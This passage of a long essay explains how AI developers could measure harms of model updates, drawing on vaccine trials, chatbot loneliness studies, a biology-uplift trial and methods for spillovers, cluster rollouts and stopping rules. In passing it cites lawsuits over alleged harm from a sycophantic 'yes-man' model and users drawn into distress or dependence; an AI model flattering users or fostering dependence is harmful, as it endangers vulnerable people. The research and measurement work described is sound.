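Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and decided to look for this harm before asking for approval. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the resulting trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants in 11 countries over four years. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. Intussusception is so rare that the researchers expected only eight cases among 60,000 infants in the weeks after a dose if the vaccine did not raise the risk.

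With so few cases, the trial could not show that there was no added risk, so it was designed to rule out a tenfold increase. With eight cases in all, the vaccine would pass only if no more than four were in the vaccine group. An independent committee could also recommend stopping early if too many cases occurred among vaccinated infants. In simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, and one as risky as RotaShield reached the limit for stopping in 85 to 91% of runs.

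RotaTeq passed, as did Rotarix, a rival vaccine tested in a trial of similar size. Once both were in wide use, researchers in several countries found a risk of about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants, according to *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine*. At three per 100,000, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had about one extra case, which nobody could have distinguished from chance.

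The caution also delayed protection against rotavirus, which killed at least 350,000 people a year before vaccination, most of them in poor countries. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that it took eight more years of research after RotaShield's withdrawal before new vaccines were licensed.

A large AI developer could enrol 70,000 users in minutes, but it would find distress harder to detect than Merck found intussusception. Intussusception has a clear medical definition, and most of the RotaShield cases had appeared within a week of a dose, so doctors knew when to look for it. Staff contacted each family 7, 14 and 42 days after every dose and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Distress has no equally clear definition and no known delay before it appears, and a developer that never contacts its users can see it only in what they type.

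### When the detector makes mistakes

The developer would probably use software that reads conversations and flags users who seem to be in distress. Suppose it catches 80% of the users in distress and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 0.22% of users on the old version, and 45% of those flagged would not be in distress. On the new version it would flag 0.244% of users.

The detector misses some cases, which shrinks the difference between the groups from 3 per 10,000 to 2.4, and its false alarms make that difference harder to see. The formula now requires about 632,000 users in each group, more than twice as many as before. Together the groups would still be only a quarter of 1% of all users. At the stricter limit of one case per 10,000, the developer would need about 5.5 million users per group, slightly more than the 1% release provides, but a company with 500 million users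 could easily find them.

A larger sample cannot help if the detector works differently on the two versions. For example, the updated assistant might change the subject sooner when someone sounds upset, so that users write less about how they feel and the detector catches 67% of cases instead of 80%. It would then flag 0.22% of users in both groups, and the developer would see no difference even with hundreds of millions of users, although the update was putting three more people in every 10,000 into distress. An update that encouraged people to talk about their feelings could instead increase flags without increasing distress.

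The developer could check for this by asking clinicians to interview some consenting users from each group. Interviews with flagged users would quickly show how many flags were wrong. Missed cases are much harder to find, because with the detector that catches 80%, only about one unflagged user in 3,300 on the old version is in distress. Clinicians would have to interview thousands of people to find a handful. Large developers rarely have too few users, and are much more likely to lack a measure of harm that they have checked.

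### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The 0.15% in the running example is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users were in more than one category. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was more than 1.2 million people and 0.07% was more than 560,000.

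To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often real conversations matched them. It acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to catch most of these conversations will also flag some harmless ones, but it did not say how often its system missed real cases or flagged harmless conversations. When a condition is this rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If 0.07% of users really had signs of psychosis or mania, the detector in the example would flag 0.16%, and 64% of those flags would be wrong.

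OpenAI warned that the figures came from an initial analysis, might change materially, and might not be comparable with later measurements. If it reported 0.18% next year, outsiders could not tell whether more users were in distress or the company had revised its guide.

The figures also do not show that ChatGPT causes distress. Some people were suicidal before they opened it and may have turned to it for that reason, perhaps because they could not afford a therapist. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, reports that a causal link is hard to establish, and also reports anecdotes of delusions in people with no earlier mental illness. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each lawsuit may describe a real tragedy, but nobody can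 use them to calculate a rate of harm or to know what would have happened to the same people without the model.

OpenAI is in a better position than anyone to find out whether one version causes more distress than another. It could give the two versions to random groups of users and apply the same distress detector to both groups. If the detector worked equally well on both versions, OpenAI could compare them without knowing the exact number of users in distress.

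The improvements OpenAI has reported are in its models' replies. In October 2025, it estimated that an update had cut the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80%. Clinicians who rated replies from different models agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users above 900 million. The same percentages of users would by then have meant more people, but OpenAI's models had also changed. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI later said that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Better replies probably help, but simulated users have no suicide risk to reduce, so these tests cannot show whether fewer real users are in danger.

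### Why more users cannot replace more weeks

If a harm is equally likely in every week of use, a developer can study fewer users by watching them for longer. To rule out a weekly risk of one in a million, it can watch 3 million users for one week or 750,000 for four weeks.

This fails for harms that build up. Suppose a year of use makes one user in 1,000 dependent on the assistant. If the cases are spread evenly over the year, about one user in 13,000 will become dependent during a four-week stage, and a stage with 39,000 users will very probably include at least one case. If dependence never develops before the sixth month, a four-week stage will include no cases, and by the time they appear the developer may have replaced the model.

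The best-known randomised trial of chatbot use lasted four weeks and had 981 participants. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups of about 109 people. Each group combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

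In the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people in the voice groups seemed slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, after an adjustment for how long each person used the chatbot. But the voices led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can make a difference appear where none exists. The revised abstract reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

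People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the month, and spent less time with others, than people who used it less. However, they had chosen how long to talk, so something else in their lives might explain both their heavier use and these outcomes. Loneliness and time with others fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and the researchers acknowledged that holidays or the season could be the reason. The trial was also too small to reveal much about rare harms. At a rate of 0.15%, only one or two of the 981 participants would have been in acute distress in a given week.

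Later trials had better comparison groups but were not much longer. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Louis Fréget and two colleagues ran one of the largest experiments so far and found that talking to an AI led people to eat more meals alone and see less of their friends and family (Fortune, 2026).

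Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) shortened the wait by studying people who already used AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, they randomly assigned 625 daily ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, which also met more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the ban ended.

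These people had been using ChatGPT for at least a month, and some for much longer, so two weeks without it could reveal effects that had taken a long time to develop. Loneliness fell most among people with the oldest accounts, while the time they spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference. That fits a harm that builds up slowly, although the researchers could not randomly assign account age. Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, and only 442 people answered the last survey. The trial also could not detect a harm that persists after people stop using AI. It measured the effect of AI assistants in general, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a particular update is safe.

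The longer studies give weaker evidence about causes. PsyPost describes a survey that followed 2,149 adults in four countries for a year to see how loneliness and social use of chatbots affected each other, but fewer than half completed all four rounds. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI predicted lower well-being. Neither study assigned anyone to use a chatbot, so unhappy people may have used them more. By contrast, Hedrih (2025) reports in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* that severely lonely students in China who talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, were less lonely after one, three and five months. Severely lonely people may benefit from a chatbot while others lose company they would otherwise have had, but none of these studies can establish that.

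### When the trial outlasts the model

Trials of misuse are short of participants, because a developer cannot ask millions of users to try making a virus and has to rely on small groups of volunteers in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

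The researchers chose their main measure in advance, which was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). These figures offer little reassurance, because the confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times that of the internet group. The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

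The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula for comparing two versions, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as they had.

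On other measures, AI seemed to help a little. People with AI did better at growing cells, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, at least with those models, but its main result doesn't prove that the models were safe.

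The models were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. By then, Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. The trial had begun in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. Participants got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days.

Hong and colleagues could have recruited enough people by repeating the trial four times in the same laboratory, but that would have taken more than seven months, and the first models would have been even further out of date by the end. They gave participants each new model as it came out, which keeps such a trial current. But the result then applies to AI access over the whole period, not to the one model the developer has to decide about.

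## Measuring effects that appear only when most people use the system

A trial that has enough users and runs long enough can still give the wrong answer if people affect one another. An ordinary trial assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on who else receives the treatment, which is usually true for drugs but often false for AI. An applicant with an AI assistant may win a job that would otherwise have gone to an applicant without one. If both are in the trial, the comparison counts that job twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's outcome, and they call the effect on the second applicant a spillover.

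In *From Human-Centered to Social-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Wang, Cooper and colleagues objected that developers judged ChatGPT by its effects on individual users and neglected its effects on groups and institutions. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release, and ChatGPT's users could rate each answer thumbs up or thumbs down. These methods can improve the answers, but they cannot reveal, for example, that universities have changed how they examine students.

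### Defining the effects

*Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) gives definitions for such cases, with infectious diseases as a main example. In a simplified version of its notation, Y(*a*, *s*) is the average outcome of people in a group, where *a* is 1 for people who have the system and 0 for people who don't, and *s* is the saturation, the share of the group that has it.

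- Direct effect = Y(1, *s*) − Y(0, *s*)
- Spillover on people without the system = Y(0, *s*) − Y(0, 0)
- Population-wide effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between people with and without the system in the same group. The spillover effect is the difference between people without the system in a group where others use it and people in a group where nobody does. The population-wide effect is the difference between everyone having the system and nobody having it. If there is no interference, meaning that one person's use does not affect other people's outcomes, the share of people using the system makes no difference, so a developer can measure the direct effect in a 1% release and expect the same effect when everyone has the system.

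Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs. Without AI, each has a 10% chance. An assistant that improves applications makes a user twice as likely to be hired as a non-user. If a share *s* of applicants use it, a non-user's chance is 10% divided by (1 + *s*), because each user counts twice in the selection.

| Share of applicants using the assistant | Users' success rate | Non-users' success rate | Direct effect | Spillover on each non-user |
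|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No users | 10.0% | Does not apply | 0 |
| 1% | 19.8% | 9.9% | +9.9 points | −0.1 points |
| 50% | 13.3% | 6.7% | +6.7 points | −3.3 points |
| 100% | 10.0% | 5.0%, for one person who gave it up | +5.0 points | −5.0 points |

A trial that gave the assistant to 1% of applicants would measure a gain of nearly ten points. If everyone then got it, there would still be 100 jobs for 1,000 people, so the population would gain nothing. In the last row, the direct effect of 5 points and the spillover of −5 points add up to a population-wide effect of zero. The trial measures only the direct effect, at a saturation where that effect is much larger.

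Even at a saturation of 1%, the assistant's ten users win about one more job than they would have without it, and the other 990 applicants lose that job between them. Each of the 990 becomes only a tenth of a percentage point less likely to be hired. To detect so small a loss, researchers would need about 1.4 million applicants in each group, compared with about 1,100 at a saturation of 50%.

Spillovers can also be good. Vaccination protects unvaccinated neighbours, so a trial in a town where nearly everyone is already vaccinated might find no direct effect because the disease has gone. Similarly, when a security team uses an AI model to repair a flaw in Linux, it protects people who have never used the model. A trial that compared users with non-users would underestimate both benefits.

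The update that may cause distress could also have spillovers. It raises distress by three cases per 10,000 users. Suppose it also holds their attention for longer, so they see their friends less, and that this would add five cases per 10,000 if everyone's friends had the update. In a 1% release, this second effect is tiny and the same in both groups, so the developer measures an increase of three per 10,000. After a full release, the increase is eight per 10,000, which is 400,000 people a week instead of 150,000.

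### Competition for fixed places

The best measurement of a spillover among jobseekers comes from a French programme that did not involve AI. In 2007 the government began paying private agencies to give intensive counselling to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues randomised the offers of counselling in two stages. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered counselling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose which jobseekers in each market would get the offer.

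After eight months, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL, jobseekers offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than those in the same areas who were not. An ordinary trial would have measured only this direct effect, and the programme would have looked successful. But the jobseekers who were not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have such work than jobseekers in areas where nobody was offered it. This spillover reduces the gain over having no programme to only 0.4 points. In the most competitive job markets, the spillover was −7.7 points. After a year, even the direct effect had disappeared.

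The spillover is less certain than it appears from these figures. Across all markets, the fall of 2.1 points was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Crépon and colleagues also could not tell whether the spillover grew with the share of jobseekers who had an offer, perhaps because the trial was too small. Only about a third of those with an offer enrolled, so even the "100%" areas were far from full saturation.

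Trials of writing tools have mostly measured direct effects. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment on 480,948 people who were joining an online labour market. Half were offered a tool that corrected spelling, grammar and style, and they were 8% more likely to be hired. Employers were just as satisfied with them, so the tool did not seem to be misleading employers. But the researchers wrote that they "cannot speak to crowd-out effects", meaning jobs that other applicants lost to people offered the tool. They expected these effects to be small because the newcomers were competing with established workers. That may only mean that the loss was spread across many people.

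Generative AI reached much of one market at once on 19 April 2023, when Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short jobs, gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for any job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million applications from the months before and after. Access to the button seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing from an employer by about 5%, but this result did not hold up under further checks.

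They found a clearer change in the market as a whole. Before workers had the button, employers were more likely to contact those whose letters closely matched the job description. Afterwards, that link weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the button, so people who still tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores instead, which could make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

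This is evidence of a spillover from generative AI, but weaker than the French evidence. The whole market changed at once, so Cui and colleagues could compare it only with its own past. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, and some of the letters counted as unassisted may have come from ChatGPT.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same site to estimate whom employers would hire if letters carried no information. Before language models, a much better tailored letter helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less for the job. Employers valued such letters because able workers found them easier to write. In a simulated market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but nobody has observed these shifts in a real market.

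Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs filled, which is consistent with the simulation's prediction of only a 1.5% fall in hiring. The simulation mainly predicts that different people get the jobs, which would not show up in a count of filled jobs. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If so, employers who switch from letters to reputation scores are replacing a useful signal with a poor one.

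Employers' use of AI can also hurt jobseekers. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, randomly offered employers an AI-written first draft of a job post. Employers who received the offer spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but hiring did not increase. Many of the extra posts came from employers who were not serious about hiring, and jobseekers wasted time applying for these jobs. The loss to jobseekers from each post was six times the value of the time the employer saved. A trial that collected data only from employers would have missed this loss to third parties.

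### Loss of variety

Suppose five teams work on the same problem, and each has a 30% chance of solving it in its own way. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. Now suppose an assistant raises a team's chance to 40% but leads every team that uses it to the same idea. If one team uses it, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 86%. If all five use it, they succeed or fail together, and the chance falls to 40%. A trial comparing teams with and without the assistant would measure the same ten-point gain whether one team used it or four.

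Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found signs of this pattern in 2024. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories also resembled one another more.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people example ideas before asking for their own, and passed each group's ideas on to later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, individual ideas were no more creative, but the ideas as a group became more varied. This may be because participants saw the AI ideas mixed with human ones, adding to them instead of replacing them. How people use AI therefore matters at least as much as how many use it.

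Using models from several companies may not restore variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more inventive. Some prompting methods made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas stayed within a shared range, and models from different providers tended to converge. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compares reliance on one family of models to a network in which everyone is connected to the same very persuasive neighbour. Earlier research on problem solving found that groups do better when their subgroups are only partly connected, because each subgroup has time to develop its own ideas before the whole group settles on one.

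These studies measured variety in stories and lists of ideas over a short period. The claim that AI will make a whole culture or science less varied is still a conjecture. People might value unusual work more when ordinary work is easy to produce.

### Shared errors

If ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently of one another, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 10%. Out of a million good applicants, all ten employers would reject the same 100,000. In both cases, each employer would find an error rate of 10% in its own trial.

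Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that an algorithm can make hiring worse once every employer uses it, even if it ranks candidates more accurately than the employers do. In their model, two employers choose in turn from the same candidates, and each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second employer gets the next name on the same list, whereas if they judge separately, the second brings new information about the remaining candidates. Under some conditions, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both use it, yet they hire worse candidates on average than if neither had.

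This was a mathematical result, but later tests suggest that models do share errors. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2022 that models trained on the same data were more likely to fail the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

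These tests establish that errors overlap, but nobody has yet shown how many real applicants, borrowers or patients are turned away everywhere as a result. To find out, researchers would need many organisations' decisions about the same people, and organisations rarely share that data.

### Pressure to join

In the last row of the jobs table, the assistant helps nobody overall, but anyone who gives it up halves their chance of getting a job. People may therefore use a system even if they would prefer that nobody had it.

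Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested for such a trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would want to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students kept their accounts, participants wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual economic measure, both products were valuable. But if everyone at their college gave up the platform together, participants would have paid an average of $28 to be without TikTok and $10 to be without Instagram.

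The first question is about what the product is worth to one person while everyone else has it. The second is about the product's effect on the whole population, and its answer has the opposite sign. A developer that cites rising use as proof of benefit is relying on the answer to the first question.

AI assistants may be a trap of this kind, but this is still conjecture. A student who uses one to understand algebra benefits regardless of what other students do. The trap is more likely where people compete, as in job applications or marks that depend on rank. The Freelancer.com results fit this pattern, because writing one's own letter became less rewarding once others had the button. A developer could cheaply ask its users both of Bursztyn's questions, although people find it hard to imagine a world without a product that everyone has.

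### Giving whole groups the same version

Cluster randomisation deals with interference by randomly assigning whole groups, such as schools or towns, to a treatment. If everyone in some towns gets the update and nobody in other towns does, the comparison includes the effect of having friends who also got it. This works if people mainly affect others in their own group, a condition that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference.

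Assigning whole towns to each version, rather than individual users, reduces precision. People in one town are alike in many ways, so another 1,000 users in the same town add less information than 1,000 users elsewhere. The number of users required rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of users per town and ρ measures how alike they are. With 50,000 users per town and a ρ of only 0.0001, the factor is about 6. To detect a rise in distress of three cases per 10,000, the developer would need 35 towns on each version, and nearly 30 even with unlimited users in each town.

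Software companies already know how to measure effects that appear only when most people use a system. David Holtz and colleagues tested a change in Airbnb's fees by randomising single listings and, separately, by randomising clusters of similar listings. Randomising single listings, the usual method, exaggerated the effect because guests put off by a more expensive listing often booked a similar one nearby.

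Towns are imperfect groups for a chatbot trial because users have friends in other towns. Suppose half of each user's friends live elsewhere, and half of all towns have the update. The trial would then find a rise in distress of 5.5 cases per 10,000 instead of the true 8, because people in towns without the update would be affected through friends in towns that have it. This kind of leakage usually makes a spillover look smaller than it is.

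It may be impossible to divide the users of a social network into separate groups. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* explains the difficulty for networks of people who use drugs. If each person's group consists of their own contacts, the groups overlap, and researchers cannot give the treatment to one group and withhold it from an overlapping one.

### Varying the saturation

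Comparing towns where everybody has the system with towns where nobody does measures the population-wide effect but does not explain it. Exam results might fall in schools with an assistant because pupils practise less or because teachers set different work. A two-level trial separates these possibilities by varying the share of people with the system from group to group, as Crépon and colleagues did. The exam results of pupils without the assistant in schools where most others have it would show the effect of the teachers' changes.

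Researchers have also used the method in Honduras, for a programme to improve the health of mothers and children. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes how they randomly assigned each village a "dosage", the share of households that would take part, and then randomly chose the households. They assumed that people could influence others in their own village but not in neighbouring ones. This assumption is far more plausible for isolated villages than for a city where many people work remotely.

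A two-level trial has to include high saturations. In the jobs example, non-users' chance of getting a job falls by 0.099 percentage points when 1% of applicants have the assistant. A developer that multiplied this by 100 would predict that non-users would have almost no chance at full saturation, but their real chance would be 5%. Other effects may appear only above some threshold. If teachers change the work they set only once half the class has an assistant, a trial at 5% and 10% saturation would not detect the change.

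Even for vaccines, such trials are "rarely conducted or justified", according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*. They require many separate groups, and in groups with intermediate saturation, some people go without a treatment that their neighbours have. This can be hard to defend if the treatment is known to work, but the objection is weaker for an AI update whose benefits are uncertain. Consent is a harder problem because a town cannot give it in the way a person can.

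### Starting groups at random times

In a stepped-wedge trial, the design that Park and colleagues listed for hospitals, each group gets the system at a randomly assigned time. Suppose a developer divides a country into 40 regions and releases a new agent in five more of them each month. In the fourth month, 20 regions have it and 20 are waiting. Researchers can compare the two sets in the same month, which removes the effect of exam season or a rival's new model. They can also compare each region with its own past.

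Releasing a system to different regions in random order is probably the most practical design for an AI company, because companies already release many products in some countries months before others. But they choose the order for legal and commercial reasons, so the early countries differ from the late ones in ways that could explain any difference in outcomes. Randomizing the order, at least among regions with the same laws, would take little extra effort and would turn an ordinary rollout into a trial.

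The design fails if the effect appears only after the rollout ends. In the example, the first regions have the agent for seven months before the last ones get it, and after that no region is left for comparison. If employers take two years to change whom they hire, the trial will end too early to measure the change. The 13-day limited stages of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon would have been far too short even if OpenAI and Google had chosen the first users by picking regions at random. People may also change their behaviour before the agent arrives, which makes the waiting regions a poor comparison. For example, a school that knows the agent will arrive in March may rewrite its assignments in January.

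### Learning from bans and outages

When a government or a technical fault removes a system from a whole population, researchers can study what changes. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. In the same period, more Italians used tools that get around internet blocks.

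Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected the whole country, but it shows little about a world without AI assistants. ChatGPT was only four months old, so most Italians had probably never depended on it, and many who did could still reach it. Four weeks was also too short to undo any changes that schools or employers had already made. If an assistant has led universities to abandon take-home essays, they won't bring them back during a short ban.

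Outages are even shorter, and they are now less informative because users can switch to a rival system. They are best suited to measuring immediate dependence, such as how much work stops when an assistant goes down for an afternoon.

Experiments that pay people to give up AI are limited in a different way because everyone else keeps access to it. Zhao and colleagues blocked AI assistants for 625 people and found that loneliness fell. That fall measures the direct effect of giving up AI at today's level of use. If the participants' friends had given it up too, they might have had more time for one another, and loneliness might have fallen further.

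### When there is only one world

All these designs need people who are not yet affected, and for AI assistants in general, few such people are left. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, and people in a town without it would still use rival assistants, work with colleagues who use them and read websites full of AI text. A developer can still test an update by keeping some towns on the old version, but that comparison only measures the effect of changing the assistant and can't show the effect of having assistants at all.

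Some effects cannot be confined to particular towns. People in every country use the same Linux kernel and read much of the same scientific literature. If AI makes software safer or fills journals with similar papers, it does so for the whole world, and researchers can compare the outcome only with the past. They then have to combine small experiments with a model of how people respond, as Galdin and Silbert did, and their estimate is reliable only if the model is accurate.

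No AI developer appears to have published a trial that randomly varied how many people in a community had a general assistant. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, ran one of the largest workplace trials of generative AI, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025). They randomly gave several thousand workers at dozens of firms an AI tool built into their office software. The workers spent less time on email, but the researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of their tasks. That may be because the trial assigned the tool to individuals, who can answer email faster on their own but can't cancel a team's weekly meeting just because they have an assistant that writes summaries.

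Developers have some reason to avoid saturation trials, because they would have to withhold a product from paying customers in some places and might learn that it helps its users by making other people worse off. But the best opportunity to run one is while the product is still uncommon. OpenAI's dots agents, for example, can already make purchases for some American subscribers. If the agents start competing for concert tickets, a trial of individual users will show that people with an agent get better seats. OpenAI could instead allow ticket purchases in randomly selected cities, vary the share of people with access from city to city, and measure how many fans without an agent still get tickets.

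## Monitoring a rollout, stopping it and reversing it

Whether a developer tries an update on random users or on whole towns, someone has to look at the results as they come in and decide whether to go on. In large drug trials this is usually the job of a data monitoring committee. Its members are doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, and while the trial runs, only they see how each group is doing. If the company paying for the trial saw the figures, it might explain away a bad month, and the doctors treating the patients might steer people away from the group that seemed to be doing worse. The committee only advises, but a company that ignored its advice to stop would have to defend the decision to ethics committees and regulators.

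Such a committee proved its value in an American trial in the late 1980s. Doctors were prescribing two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to people who had survived a heart attack and still had irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which often come before sudden death, so nearly everyone expected them to save lives. In April 1989 the committee saw that more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo, and recommended stopping that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

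AI developers mostly have their own staff monitor rollouts. These engineers may work beside the people who built the update, and no large developer appears to have let an outside committee see the results of an ordinary update as they came in.

### Looking early without raising false alarms

If two versions are equally safe, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that five tests, spaced evenly through the trial, give at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. The figure would be 23% if the tests used separate data, but each test includes all the data from the earlier ones. A developer who tests every hour on a live dashboard will almost certainly get a false alarm if the testing goes on long enough. In 2015 Optimizely, which sells A/B testing software, switched to a statistical method that stays valid however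 often customers check their results.

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed before a trial starts, under which the trial ends early. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, a rule that checks the data several times must require stronger evidence at each check than a single test would. Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977 requiring equally strong evidence at every check. With five checks, the difference between the groups must be 2.41 times what chance would typically produce, instead of the 1.96 times required in a single test. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 a threshold that falls over the five checks, from 4.56 times at the first to 2.04 times at the last.

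Suppose the developer in the running example admits users in five weekly batches, with 57,400 on each version per batch, and watches each batch for a week. By the end it will have the 287,000 users per version that a single comparison needs. The table shows how many extra cases of distress on the new version would stop the trial.

| Look | Users on each version so far | Extra cases to expect if the update is harmful | Extra cases needed to stop (Pocock) | Extra cases needed to stop (O'Brien and Fleming) |
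|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,400 | 17 | 33 | 63 |
| 2 | 114,800 | 34 | 47 | 63 |
| 3 | 172,200 | 52 | 57 | 63 |
| 4 | 229,600 | 69 | 66 | 63 |
| 5 | 287,000 | 86 | 74 | 63 |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is a difference of 63 cases at every check. That difference would be overwhelming in the first batch but only fairly large by the fifth.

Researchers testing whether a drug works often prefer the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which requires stronger evidence to stop a trial early. Early results vary widely, so a trial that stops at the first good month will probably exaggerate the benefit. At the final analysis, the boundary is only slightly stricter than a single test, which would have needed 60 extra cases.

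Pocock's boundary seems better for the distress update, because missing a real harm would be much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm keeps users on the old version for a few more weeks, while a missed harm leads to a full release that puts 150,000 more people in distress every week. Pocock's boundary has a 12% chance of stopping the harmful update at the first look, compared with about one in 2,000 for O'Brien and Fleming's. If the update were three times as harmful, those chances would rise to nearly nine in ten for Pocock's and just under one in four for O'Brien and Fleming's.

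The timing of a stop matters more in a staged release than in a drug trial. If the developer widens the release from 1% to 5% to 25% of users between looks at the data, the extra cases per week rise from 1,500 to 7,500 to 37,500. A boundary that is hard to cross early and easy to cross late would then stop the release only after most of the damage had occurred.

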